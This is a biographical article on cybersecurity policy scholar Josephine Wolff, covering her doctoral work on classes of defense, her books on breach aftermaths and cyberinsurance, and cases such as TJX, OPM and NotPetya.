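# Josephine Wolff: Career, Books and Public Writing on Cybersecurity and AI Liability

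## Education and doctoral research at MIT, to 2015

Josephine Wolff is a professor of cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Tufts describes her research as covering the costs of computer security incidents, who bears them, how liability is divided among the people involved, and what lessons people draw from the incidents.

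Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or failed to prevent. In computer security it mostly concerns failure to prevent harm, because the person who caused the harm is often a criminal in another country whom nobody can usefully sue. After a data breach, in which someone obtains information without permission, the people who lost money therefore tend to look for a company that could have stopped it. A customer whose card number leaked may blame the shop, as may the bank that has to issue a new card, while the shop blames the firm that sold it the software. Each may have a case, since a breach can pass through several organizations' systems before anyone loses money.

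The standard advice for protecting a computer system is defense in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. An office might require passwords, put a firewall (a filter on network traffic) between its computers and the internet, and encrypt its files. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open which layers to add and who should add them. Wolff tried to answer those two questions in her doctoral thesis.

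### From mathematics to policy

Wolff earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Princeton in 2010. She had expected since high school to become a mathematician, as she recalled in *‘It Is an Act of Faith’*, a first-person essay published in Tufts Now in June 2026. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, had "loomed very large" for her, and she had done a research project on Madame Du Châtelet, who translated Newton's *Principia* into French. At college she met people who were a lot better at mathematics. She came to think that she might complete the major if she worked as hard as she could, and that she could enjoy mathematics the way a listener enjoys classical music, but that she would never come up with original mathematics.

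Wolff describes cybersecurity as in some ways the opposite of theoretical mathematics, because the work is never finished. A researcher can prove how secure an encryption algorithm is, but people then have to protect the keys and update the software, and in practice "1,000 things are going to go wrong." She has been most interested in how to connect the rigorous technical part to the imperfect human part, and how to describe what happens there accurately without simply blaming the humans. That last point bears directly on liability. If an employee clicks a link in a forged email and a firm's whole customer file leaks, an investigator can attribute the leak to human error or go on to ask why a single click could expose the whole file.

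In the essay, Wolff also describes her subject as the near past. She tells students that she teaches what has already happened because she cannot teach the future. She judges a new regulation partly by comparing it with earlier ones, assuming that much of the future will resemble the past. She wrote this eleven years after finishing her doctorate, and careers usually look more orderly in hindsight, but the description fits her thesis, which relies largely on analyzing past incidents.

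Wolff went from Princeton to MIT, where she earned a master's degree in technology and policy in 2012 and then a doctorate in engineering systems, a field that studies large technical systems together with the organizations and rules around them. She worked in the advanced network architecture group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), which hired her in 2015, she worked there on security design patterns, or reusable solutions to recurring problems, for "misbehavior" within applications, and on policy for attribution, accountability and anonymity of online identities. Attribution can conflict with anonymity because a system that helps identify who sent a threat also helps identify who sent a complaint about the government.

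While a student, Wolff also interned at the Department of Defense, in the White House science office and on Microsoft's technology policy team. In 2011 she was a Google Policy Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties online. She had also begun to write about computer security for *Slate* and other magazines. When RIT announced her appointment, Wolff said that cybersecurity is "by no means a purely technical problem," because the policies of governments and organizations affect which technical protections people actually use.

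### What the layers are for

In her 181-page thesis, *Classes of defense for computer systems*, completed in 2015, Wolff tried to give defense in depth a logic that it lacked. Her supervisor was David D. Clark, a computer scientist who helped shape the internet's basic protocols in the 1980s. Wolff presented the work that April at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, where she was a fellow. The Berkman Center's announcement of her talk, *Classes of defense for computer systems* (2015), opens by stating that there is "no silver bullet" for defending computer systems. So everyone has to combine defenses, but no clear model existed of how classes of defense relate to classes of attack, or of which defensive jobs suit engineers, managers or policy-makers.

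Without such a model, counting layers can mislead. Suppose a company asks its staff for two passwords instead of one. It has nominally added a layer, but an employee fooled by a forged login page into typing the first password will probably type the second too. A limit on how many customer records one account can download in an hour would do more against this attacker, because it still works after the passwords are stolen. Extra safeguards also cost money and frustrate users, some of whom will look for a way around them. To judge a new layer, one needs to know which step of an attack it blocks and whether an existing layer already blocks that step.

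Wolff opened the thesis with an example from her own university. In 2013, after an embarrassing attack, MIT made a set of changes to its computer security, only one of which addressed that attack. The other changes may still have been reasonable, since an institution can use the attention that follows an attack to fix other weaknesses, and the next attacker may try a different route. But the example shows how little of a response can address the event that prompted it. An administrator who counted the new measures would have thought MIT much better protected against a repeat than it was.

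### Two kinds of defense

Wolff's proposed model starts from the attacker. In a serious incident, the attacker usually acquires one capability, uses it to get a more powerful one, and often works through several intermediaries before reaching the final goal, which may be money, secrets or disruption. Press reports, lawsuits and policy proposals concentrate on a small part of this sequence. They tend to focus on why one central defender failed, typically the organization that controlled something the attacker exploited near the start.

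Wolff divided the possible defenses into two frameworks, which she meant to complement each other. Access defense covers safeguards that restrict the computer capabilities attackers use to carry out a breach, such as passwords and software updates that fix security flaws. Harm limitation covers safeguards for when attackers gain those capabilities anyway. These limit the damage by keeping attackers from getting what they want, for example by blocking the payments they depend on.

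The split matters because different people are suited to each job. Application designers, who build things like email services and payment pages, are well placed for access defense because they know what their program is for. Sending ten thousand messages in a morning is normal for a newsletter service but very odd for a personal email account, and the designer of the email service can build that distinction into it. Someone who sees only network traffic has a much harder time telling the two apart.

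Policy-makers can do little about how a particular program handles a login, but they can monitor and regulate the flows of money that many attackers eventually need, even if their attacks don't start with a bank's computers. Wolff also gave policy-makers the task of collecting data on the events that lead up to successful attacks, to work out who could have intervened and when.

Organizations and their administrators stand between these two groups. Wolff assigned them mainly to what she called digital harms, meaning harms that an attacker inflicts directly through computer capabilities. An administrator may be unable to keep out every intruder and cannot control what a thief later does with stolen files, but can restrict the information that flows out of the network. That measure is partly access defense and partly harm limitation, so the two frameworks overlap here.

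Harm limitation also applies to fewer attacks than its name suggests. It works best when the attacker still needs something from other people after the break-in, as a thief needs a buyer or a bank. A spy who wants to read a document has succeeded once they have read it, and there is no payment to block. Against such attacks, defenders rely almost entirely on access defense and on controlling outbound information.

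### What one university could see

Wolff used MIT's records of security incidents from 2005 to 2014 to test these ideas against ordinary events as well as famous ones. Ten years of records from one institution are valuable because victims often prefer not to disclose incidents. A university's security staff can record which machines on their network were compromised and how they responded, and over a decade they can see which kinds of incident become more or less common.

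Such records contain much less about what happened after an intrusion. If an intruder takes over a computer in a student dormitory and uses it to send fraudulent email to strangers, the university sees only a misbehaving computer, and the recipients probably never learn which computer sent the email. A campus log can therefore list many incidents without showing the final harm from most of them, which makes it a poor basis for deciding which safeguards prevented the most damage. MIT is also unusual in having many technically able users, and a bank or a hospital might have had quite different problems over the same decade.

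This gap became part of Wolff's argument. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choices produced it. Externalities are a familiar explanation for weak security, because the university pays for a safeguard that benefits strangers. Wolff added that poor visibility makes the problem worse, since even a defender who wants to help may not know enough about the rest of the attack to see where to step in. A legal duty to pay could correct the incentive but would not by itself supply the missing knowledge, so her proposal that governments collect incident data is as important to the argument as anything in it about money.

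### The TJX breach

One of the four cases in the thesis is the theft of payment-card data from TJX, the American company that owns the discount chains T.J. Maxx and Marshalls. TJX disclosed the breach in January 2007 and later reported that it involved about 45.7 million card numbers. According to US prosecutors, the thieves, led by a hacker named Albert Gonzalez, got in through the wireless network of a Marshalls store in 2005. TJX was using WEP, an encryption standard that researchers had shown how to break in 2001. From the store, the group reached the company's central systems and installed a program that copied card numbers as TJX processed purchases. They moved the data to servers they controlled, sold some of the numbers, and had other numbers written onto the magnetic stripes of blank cards, which accomplices used to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars at a time from ATMs.

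Access defense applies to the first half of this story. Better wireless encryption would have closed the route the group used. Stricter separation between the shops' networks and the central systems would have limited an intruder in one store to that store's data. Close control over which programs could run on the payment servers might have exposed the copying software. It was up to TJX to provide all of these defenses, which helps explain why banks and customers sued the company.

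The theft had not yet earned the group anything, though, because the card numbers still had to be sold or used. TJX had one more chance to intervene as the files left its network, when a check on large outbound transfers could have raised an alarm. After that, limiting the harm was up to banks, regulators and police, who had no part in the choice of wireless encryption at a Marshalls store. Banks could cancel the affected cards once they knew which ones they were, or refuse a run of unusual withdrawals. Regulators and police could follow the proceeds, which the group had to move through online currencies and foreign bank accounts.

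How far this should reduce the blame on TJX is debatable. The company had kept using a protection that experts had known for years was broken, and a safeguard at the start of an attack protects against every later use of the data, including unforeseen ones. But a thief shut out of TJX could have tried another retailer, and the group did attack several, while all the stolen numbers had to pass through the same few card networks to be turned into cash. Wolff concluded from her comparison of cases that responsibility for defense should extend beyond the central defender and beyond preventing access.

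The card networks had a remedy that no single retailer could impose. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip card produces a new code each time, so a copied code is of little use for counterfeiting. Much of Europe had moved to chips while American shops still used stripes. In October 2015, a few months after Wolff finished her thesis, the major networks changed their American rules so that the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops would generally fall on whichever party, the bank or the merchant, had not adopted the chip.

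## Rochester, fellowships and the first book, 2015 to 2019

In August 2015 Wolff took her first faculty post, as an assistant professor of public policy at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State. She was also affiliated with its computing security department, so the post combined the two subjects of her thesis. The department was three years old, and RIT was one of the first American universities to have one.

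RIT said she would teach general courses on policy evaluation and on ethics in public policy. She would also teach cybersecurity policy and law to undergraduates and graduate students, as core classes for the computing security program. Bo Yuan, who chaired that department, wanted students to know which technologies they could use in a real incident, and when, "so they can keep themselves out of trouble." For example, American law generally forbids security workers who trace stolen files to a stranger's server from breaking in to delete them, even if they have the skill.

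Wolff was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center in 2014–15, when she presented her thesis there, and she stayed on as a faculty associate after moving to Rochester. In 2016 she was a fellow of the Cybersecurity Initiative at New America, a think tank in Washington. She was working on a project about the economic and legal aftermath of a decade of cybersecurity incidents, according to a biography from those years at Aspen Ideas, which runs a public festival of talks. That project became her first book.

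### When a safeguard weakens another

In her thesis, Wolff had asked which layers of defense were worth adding. In *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems* (2016), she looked at layers that make a system less safe. She argued that because the parts of a complex system affect one another, a new safeguard can interfere with older ones or create a vulnerability. Yet organizations, she argued, tend to assume that more defenses, and more expensive ones, will protect them better.

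Wolff gave examples of several categories of these effects, proposed a scheme for classifying them, and suggested some ways to avoid them. She drew on the theory of unintended consequences, which concerns how deliberate actions lead to results nobody wanted, and on the "duality of technology," the idea that people shape a technology that then shapes what they do.

Wolff later cited a simple example from this research, a rule that makes staff change their passwords regularly. The rule is meant to make a stolen password useless after a few months. But people who have to memorize a new password four times a year tend to choose ones that are easy to vary, such as a season followed by the year, so someone who has stolen last autumn's password can guess this winter's. The new rule weakens the older safeguard, the password itself, and administrators who trust the rule may pay less attention to suspicious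 logins.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other even when no one becomes careless. *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Chua, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parents who tell their children to put a false age in their online profiles. This protects the child's privacy but can cause errors in an automated filter that looks for bullying. The paper classifies disrupting other safeguards as one of seven kinds of harm, along with displacing the problem elsewhere, encouraging complacency, imposing costs, enabling misuse, misclassifying people and amplifying the original harm.

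Examples like these show that an extra safeguard can do damage, but not how often it does. A company could reasonably conclude from them that it should test a new safeguard alongside its existing ones and with the people who will have to use it, but not that it should have fewer safeguards.

### Following a breach to the end

MIT Press published *You'll See This Message When It Is Too Late* on November 13, 2018. Wolff complains in the book that people forget breaches too quickly. A large theft of data leads to headlines, panic and lawsuits, and then a larger one replaces it in the news. Readers then see the older incident as small and technically outdated. Ben Rothke, a security manager who reviewed the book for the RSA Conference, an industry event, recalled that 50,000 stolen records had seemed like a lot when regulators first investigated the Wyndham hotel chain.

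Wolff instead followed each incident from the first technical flaw through the investigations and lawsuits to its effect on later security measures. This takes patience, because it can be years before anyone knows who will pay. She chose nine cases from 2005 to 2015 and grouped them by what the attackers wanted.

| Motive | Case | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Money | TJX | Stole payment-card numbers from a retailer |
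| Money | South Carolina Department of Revenue | Stole millions of tax records |
| Money | GameOver Zeus and CryptoLocker | Infected computers and locked people's files for ransom |
| Espionage | DigiNotar | Issued false certificates for Google's domain |
| Espionage | Unit 61398 of the Chinese army | Spied on companies, mostly American |
| Espionage | US Office of Personnel Management | Copied the records of federal workers and applicants for security clearances |
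| Vengeance | Spamhaus | Flooded an anti-spam organization's servers with traffic |
| Vengeance | Sony Pictures | Published stolen emails and internal records |
| Vengeance | Ashley Madison | Published the customer data of a dating site for people seeking affairs |

The three groups overlap. In The Bridge's *Cybersecurity* issue (2019), a collection of articles from the National Academy of Engineering, Wolff noted that other criminals used the data from Sony and Ashley Madison for fraud. The Russian group behind GameOver Zeus stole money and also passed information to its government. Stuxnet, a program that damaged an Iranian uranium plant, fits none of them.

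Wolff grouped the cases by motive because she thought motive determined the last steps of an attack, which are the hardest for the attacker to replace. Someone who fails to guess a password can send a forged email instead, or look for a flaw in the software. But card thieves like those who robbed TJX always have to sell or use the numbers, so blocking that step may achieve more than blocking the first one.

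### The Office of Personnel Management

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), in effect the US government's personnel department, disclosed that intruders had copied information about 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for security clearances. Applicants have to answer long questionnaires about their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators attributed the theft to the Chinese government.

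Wolff recounts in The Bridge that the congressional hearings focused on OPM's lack of encryption, software to detect intruders, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. OPM officials blamed other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards. They said these agencies had delayed improvements or failed to make clear what they expected.

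The lack of encryption was probably the weakest of the complaints, although encryption was the first safeguard many people thought of. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, testified that it would not have helped, because the intruders had valid login details and the system would have decrypted the files for them. They had obtained a login belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks, so another organization's security was part of the problem.

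The costs came in over several years. In September 2015 the government signed a contract worth about $133 million for services to protect the victims from identity theft. These services are a common remedy after the theft of financial data, but a poor one for espionage, since an intelligence service has little reason to open credit cards in its targets' names. It might instead use the files to find an official with large debts who could be persuaded to sell secrets, and a credit report would not show that the files had been used this way.

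Unions and individual employees also sued. A federal judge dismissed their cases in 2017, largely because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that courts can remedy. An appeals court revived some of the claims in June 2019, after the book had come out, and the parties settled in 2022 for $63 million. That is about $3 for each of the 21.5 million people, though only those who had suffered a loss could claim. KeyPoint's successor paid $3 million and taxpayers paid the rest, so the settlement gave OPM's managers little direct reason to spend more on security.

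OPM still deserved much of the criticism, because its inspector general had warned about its security for years before the breach. Wolff objected, as she had in her thesis, to inquiries that examine only one organization.

### Who else could have acted

Officials also blamed one another after thieves stole South Carolina's tax records. Governor Nikki Haley faulted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for not telling the state to encrypt them, and the IRS answered that NIST was responsible for security standards. State legislators were angry that the revenue department had not required multifactor authentication, which it had earlier declined to buy for a sum in the low five figures, according to Ben Smith's review of *You'll See This Message When It Is Too Late* for the Cybersecurity Canon, a project that recommends books to security professionals.

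Lists of recommended safeguards make such disputes easier to start and harder to settle. In 2019, NIST's catalogue had 115 safeguards for systems where a failure would do limited harm and 170 for systems where it would do the most harm. Wolff pointed out that there was little evidence of which ones reduce the risk of a breach. An organization can therefore say that nobody told it which safeguards were essential, while its critics can nearly always find one it lacked.

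Following the advice doesn't guarantee safety either. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital documents a web browser uses to check that a site is genuine. It kept the computers that issued them on a separate part of its network, in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan, a key card and a PIN. Two employees had to approve every certificate. In 2011 an intruder broke in anyway and issued false certificates for Google's domain. Someone probably then used them to capture the passwords of thousands of people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt.

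The attack on Spamhaus in 2013 is the clearest example of harm that the victim could not have prevented alone. Spamhaus publishes lists of spam senders that email providers use to block messages. The attackers sent requests to servers in the domain name system, the internet's address book, and forged them to look as if they came from Spamhaus. The servers sent their much larger replies to Spamhaus, and the traffic knocked Spamhaus's own servers offline. This worked because many operators let their domain name servers answer requests from anyone. One project estimated that there were 21.7 million such servers at the time. Experts had long advised operators to restrict them, but the work would have benefited Spamhaus rather than the operators.

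This is a strong argument for giving the operators some responsibility, but liability would be an awkward way to do it. Each server contributed a tiny part of the harm, and the operators were spread over many countries, so Spamhaus could hardly have sued them all. Requiring operators to restrict their servers in advance would avoid having to divide up the damage, though someone would still have to enforce the rule. Such rules, which require safeguards, tests or reports before harm occurs, are called ex ante regulation.

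CryptoLocker is a problem for Wolff's view that the last steps of an attack are hard to replace. Earlier thieves needed banks, card networks or buyers of stolen data, all of whom could obstruct them. The criminals behind CryptoLocker avoided the banks by locking people's files and selling access back to the owners for cryptocurrency. They also spread the losses over thousands of individuals, so no bank or card company lost enough to make it act, and there was no class action of the kind that followed other breaches. Wolff describes this change herself. Her claim holds up better as one about speed, since criminals change how they get paid less often than they change how they break in.

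The last step in the attack on Sony Pictures was publicity. North Korea stole the company's emails in 2014 and released them, and journalists wrote about what they contained. Sony's lawyers argued that reporters should not use the material. The coverage helped the attackers embarrass Sony, but Wolff considered it problematic to regulate the press and the websites that spread the material, because some intermediaries could limit the harm from an attack only by giving up something more important.

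### How far to spread the responsibility

The last part of the book has one chapter each on software designers, organizations and policy-makers, the same three groups among whom Wolff divided the work in her thesis. Although she spreads responsibility across these groups, she does not excuse the victim. According to Rothke, she puts most of the blame for the Sony breach on Sony, which had repeatedly failed to learn from earlier breaches. Rothke liked the book and thought it would change how readers think about information security.

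Smith was more reserved. He thought the book was good for people interested in the subject but did not recommend it for the Canon's Hall of Fame, and he noted that it offers no easy solutions. He credited Wolff with showing why rules about what organizations do may work better than rules about outcomes. The book also covers intermediary liability, the idea that those who carry or handle data for others should be held responsible for some of the harm. Smith understood Wolff to regard this concept as poorly defined and possibly unenforceable.

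Almost everyone online passes on data from someone else, so the idea could apply to nearly anyone. Smith's example is an internet provider that could spot malicious software in the traffic to a customer. The provider may have no incentive to look, and looking would mean monitoring its customers' communications. A court would need a way to decide how much the provider should have done and what share of the loss it owes. Without one, adding more defendants could lead to a longer dispute like the one in South Carolina.

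Sharing the cost of a breach also requires knowing how large it was. Wolff's *How Much Do Cybersecurity Breaches Really Cost and Why Does It Matter?*, written for Econofact after she moved to Tufts, cites estimates ranging from $11 million to $4.9 billion for the losses from the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. The thieves got in with a login stolen from Target's heating and air-conditioning contractor. Banks, card networks and customers bear much of the cost of such incidents. Breached companies often say damage to their reputation is among their largest costs, but most studies of share prices have found only a small, brief effect.

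### Writing for the public

At Rochester, Wolff continued to write regularly for *Slate* and also published in *The Atlantic*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Times* and other outlets. When she joined RIT, she said that technical innovation both influences and is shaped by "fundamentally human stories."

The day after her book came out, the *Times* published *How Do You Get Students to Think Like Criminals?* (2018), in which Wolff questioned how universities were training security workers. American employers had advertised 313,735 cybersecurity jobs in a year, in a field that employed 715,000 people, and universities were rushing to create degrees. Wolff thought her own program did a good job, but she worried that formal training might neglect the habit of looking at systems in unconventional ways to see how to cause trouble with them.

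Many of her students went on to jobs attacking clients' systems to find weaknesses. A course can give them tools and a checklist of places to look, but the best attackers find weaknesses nobody has thought of, and a teacher can't put those on a syllabus. University courses also have set schedules and clear grading rules, which tend to suit students who do as they are told.

Wolff described one attempt to teach the missing skill. Two security researchers, Gregory Conti and James Caroland, gave a class very little notice of an exam on which students had to write the first 100 digits of pi. The researchers expected the students to cheat but would fail anyone they caught. All 20 students cheated successfully. The exercise is appealing, but because everyone passed, it can't show who has a talent for finding weaknesses or whether anyone acquired it in class.

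Wolff also cited RIT graduates, who often said they had learned more from security clubs and competitions than from their courses. She did not think this was necessarily bad or unique to cybersecurity. She wrote that she had learned a great deal herself from working on her college newspaper.

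## The Fletcher School and the study of cyberinsurance, from 2019

Wolff moved to the Fletcher School in 2019 as an assistant professor of cybersecurity policy. The school mainly prepares people for careers in diplomacy, government and international business. Wolff has since become a full professor, with a second appointment in computer science. She is also Fletcher's associate dean for research and directs its Hitachi Center for Technology and International Affairs.

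Her projects listed by Tufts University include a study of how the US government has responded to attacks by foreign states and another on whether sanctions on cryptocurrency help against ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The sanctions are an example of what her thesis called harm limitation, since they target the payment rather than the break-in.

In *Early GDPR Penalties* (2021), Wolff and N. Atallah analyzed the fines that European regulators imposed through May 2020 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Regulators can fine a company without showing that any particular customer lost money, whereas many breach lawsuits fail because the plaintiffs can't show such a loss. But the law had applied for only two years by then, and big cases take longer than that. Britain's regulator, for example,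 announced in 2019 that it meant to fine British Airways £183 million for a breach, but didn't issue the final fine, of £20 million, until October 2020.

Wolff kept writing for general readers. In May 2020 she argued that sharing personal data might help fight COVID-19 but carried long-term privacy risks, according to Tufts Now's *Protecting Digital Privacy While Fighting A Pandemic*. In May 2021 ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut 5,500 miles of pipe that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Wolff analyzed the attack in *The Washington Post* and discussed it in an interview with *Scientific American*. The Fletcher School's *Hacker Attack on Essential Pipeline Shows Infrastructure Weaknesses* excerpts the interview. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half of it. The company's chief executive told Congress that the intruders had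 used an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

### How cyberinsurance became a separate product

Cyberinsurance covers losses from breaches, ransomware and other computer incidents. Wolff's second book, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (MIT Press, 2022), traces its history from the "Internet Security Liability" policies of the late 1990s.

Demand for cyberinsurance grew once companies had to disclose their breaches. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of residents' personal information, partly because someone had stolen data on thousands of state employees from a state data center. People began to learn how often companies lost their data, and they sued. Insurers then began to sell coverage for the legal costs. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota,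 and Wolff cite a 2015 survey in which a breached firm's legal costs averaged $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

Many companies thought their existing insurance covered cyberattacks. A business usually carries general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues it over an injury or, often, a violation of privacy. After hackers stole the details of about 77 million PlayStation accounts in 2011, Sony filed a claim under such a policy. A New York judge ruled in 2014 that the policy covered privacy violations by Sony, not by the hackers.

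Other insurers won similar cases, as law professor Shauhin Talesh of the University of California, Irvine, explains in *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy* (2022), a review of Wolff's book. Talesh finds these victories surprising because courts usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Insurers did less well with policies against computer fraud. One federal appeals court decided in 2016 that such a policy did not cover payments the company itself had authorized, even as part of a swindler's scheme. Another decided in 2018 that a policy did cover a company whose employees had sent money after receiving fraudulent emails.

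Businesses learned from the rulings that they needed a separate policy for computer incidents, and insurers were glad to sell them one. According to Talesh, Wolff criticizes this separation most sharply. Nobody can list all the ways a computer might cause a loss, whereas an insurer can list the main ways a car does. The value of a customer file and the cost of losing customers' trust are also hard to state, while an insurer knows roughly what a warehouse is worth and can therefore insure it against nearly everything. Wolff recommends separate policies only for risks that are really new. If someone causes a crash by tampering with a car's software, for instance, the car's insurer already knows a great deal about what crashes cost.

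If insurers followed the recommendation and divided computer crime among their car, property and liability departments, they could be left with no single team building up expertise in it. Schwarcz and Wolff have since suggested that insurers may find AI risk harder to understand for the same reason, since it is spread over many kinds of policy.

Wolff also blames governments for passing few strict security requirements and hoping insurers would do the work. She wants regulators to supply what insurers lack, above all reliable data on incidents and evidence about which safeguards work. Her main example of a better approach is Singapore, which in 2016 began a project that created a standard vocabulary for incidents and a database of losses. Singapore later developed a $1 billion pool to help cover claims. Talesh's review calls this a measurable success, but the achievements it describes concern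 cooperation and data, not a fall in breaches.

In a review, Talesh calls the book "essential and foundational" and accepts its conclusion that leaving cybersecurity mainly to a market led by insurers is a mistake. Talesh had already reached a similar view from other evidence. In *Uncle Sam Re* (2021), based on sixty interviews across the industry, Cunningham and Talesh wrote that insurers had yet to fulfill early hopes that they would improve their customers' security. Wolff relied mostly on lawsuits, policies, government records and press coverage, so the agreement between the two somewhat strengthens their shared conclusion.

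### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to more than 2,000 organizations around the world. It traveled inside an update to Ukrainian accounting software, encrypted the hard drives it reached and demanded about $300 in bitcoin. But it overwrote the part of the disk a computer needs to start, so victims had little chance of recovering their files even if they paid. Estimates of the total damage run to about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, Australia and several other countries blamed Russia, which had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014. Russia denied responsibility.

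Mondelez, the American company that makes Oreos, had to shut down 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. Its property insurance from Zurich covered damage to data and software, including from malicious code. On June 1, 2018, Zurich refused to pay, citing the policy's war exclusion, which ruled out coverage for losses caused by war or warlike acts. In July Zurich withdrew the refusal and offered $10 million as a first payment, which Mondelez said never arrived. In October Mondelez sued for $100 million.

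The drug company Merck had much more at stake. NotPetya infected 30,000 of its computers and left it unable to meet demand for Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Merck estimated the damage at $870 million, though it sued its insurers for $1.3 billion. It had $1.75 billion of property cover, with a $150 million deductible. Most of its thirty or so insurers and reinsurers had also cited war exclusions.

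Zurich's clause applied to "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Wolff traced that phrase through eighty years of lawsuits in *“Cyberwar by Almost Any Definition”* (2021). After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the parents of a sailor named Howard Rosenau claimed on his $1,000 life insurance policy. The Idaho Supreme Court ruled for them because the United States had not declared war until the next day. A federal appeals court ruled for the insurer in the case of a captain who died in the same attack, because his policy had broader wording and the judges thought anyone would call Pearl Harbor war. One insurer then added the words "whether declared or not" to its exclusion.

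In 1970 two hijackers working for a Palestinian group took over a Pan Am jet, which their associates blew up in Cairo after the passengers had escaped. Pan Am claimed $24.3 million. Its insurers called the hijacking an act of war, but the courts disagreed, partly because the insurers could have explicitly excluded hijackings, which they soon began to do.

Each lost case had led to broader exclusions, but Zurich's clause still depended on who had acted and whether the action resembled war. Zurich had strong evidence of who was responsible, since several governments had blamed a state engaged in an armed conflict. But those governments took eight months to do so publicly, and the evidence is weaker for most attacks.

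The second question was harder because the same code paralyzed hospitals and power companies in Ukraine and disrupted email at Mondelez, a snack company based in Chicago. A court could have called the whole attack warlike or considered each victim separately. Mondelez argued that the clause was vague and that its insurer should bear the consequences. The Pan Am case also helped Mondelez, because the judges had given weight to the distance between the loss and the fighting.

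*How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance*, Wolff's 2021 column for Brookings, argued that other companies would get little use from a policy that excluded all government intrusions, because governments carry out so many, including ordinary spying. She also asked politicians to choose their words carefully. Senator Dick Durbin had called a Russian espionage campaign "virtually a declaration of war," a remark an insurer's lawyer could quote to argue that an intrusion was an act of war.

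A New Jersey judge, Thomas Walsh, ruled for Merck in an opinion dated December 6, 2021, holding that the company could reasonably take the exclusion to mean the use of armed forces. He noted that the insurers had known about attacks by states and had left the wording virtually unchanged for years. The law firm Kennedys criticized the decision in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, noting that the judge had not relied on any doubt about Russia's role. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in the autumn of 2022 on undisclosed terms, so their case produced no ruling on what counts as warlike.

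Wolff argued that exclusions for very large attacks should depend on the victims, the effects and the scale rather than on who was behind the attack, which is harder to establish. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had suggested something similar, with one exclusion for catastrophes of any origin, including accidents, and a second, narrower one for war.

Both proposals deal more directly with what insurers fear about such attacks, which is that many policyholders will suffer losses at once from the same cause (correlated risk). An insurer can limit its losses from hurricanes by selling policies in different regions, but it can't do the same with a flaw in Windows, because customers everywhere use Windows. However, an exclusion based on total scale makes a company's coverage depend on how many other firms are hit, which it can't control. A company with a $2 million loss might be covered if the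 attack hit fifty firms but not if it hit five thousand.

In August 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks from separate cyber policies starting in March 2023. That rule considers scale, but insurers still have to decide whether a state was responsible. Cunningham and Talesh have drafted a law under which the US government would certify who was behind an attack and help pay once total losses passed $10 billion. In return, insurers would give up their war exclusions and require better security from customers.

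### Why it did little for security

Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once someone else will bear the loss. In an interview in *Managing AI Risks*, Wolff (2026) described the insurer's problem as making sure that a customer with cover does not "run straight towards" the risk. Insurers address this by using deductibles and requiring safeguards, such as sprinklers for fire insurance.

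In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyberinsurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts to customers who used them. Because insurers renew policies every year, they could also update their demands much faster than a government could change a regulation. The market grew, but in Wolff's account it helped companies pay for incidents and did little to prevent them.

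One reason was missing data. Companies rarely had to report incidents other than breaches of personal information, and most kept quiet to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. Even an insurer's own claims files had gaps. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers whom insurers send to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want anyone to write down which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the document. This can help the client in a lawsuit, but it leaves the insurer unable to tell which safeguards failed.

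Old data can also mislead insurers because criminals, unlike fires, adapt to defenses. If companies keep good backups, for example, attackers can start threatening to publish the files as well. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far more than insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires about security measures such as encryption and multifactor authentication. A company can truthfully say it uses multifactor authentication and still have an old account without it, like the one at Colonial Pipeline. A technical inspection might find the account, but inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can go to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire.

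So most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. The alternative, risk-based pricing, charges each customer according to its own measured risk, so better safeguards lower the premium. Suppose two retailers are the same size, a serious attack would cost either one $1 million, the insurer would pay all of it, and the insurer needs $10,000 per customer for expenses and profit.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
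|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Average loss per year | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium by revenue and industry | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Premium by measured risk | $20,000 | $60,000 |

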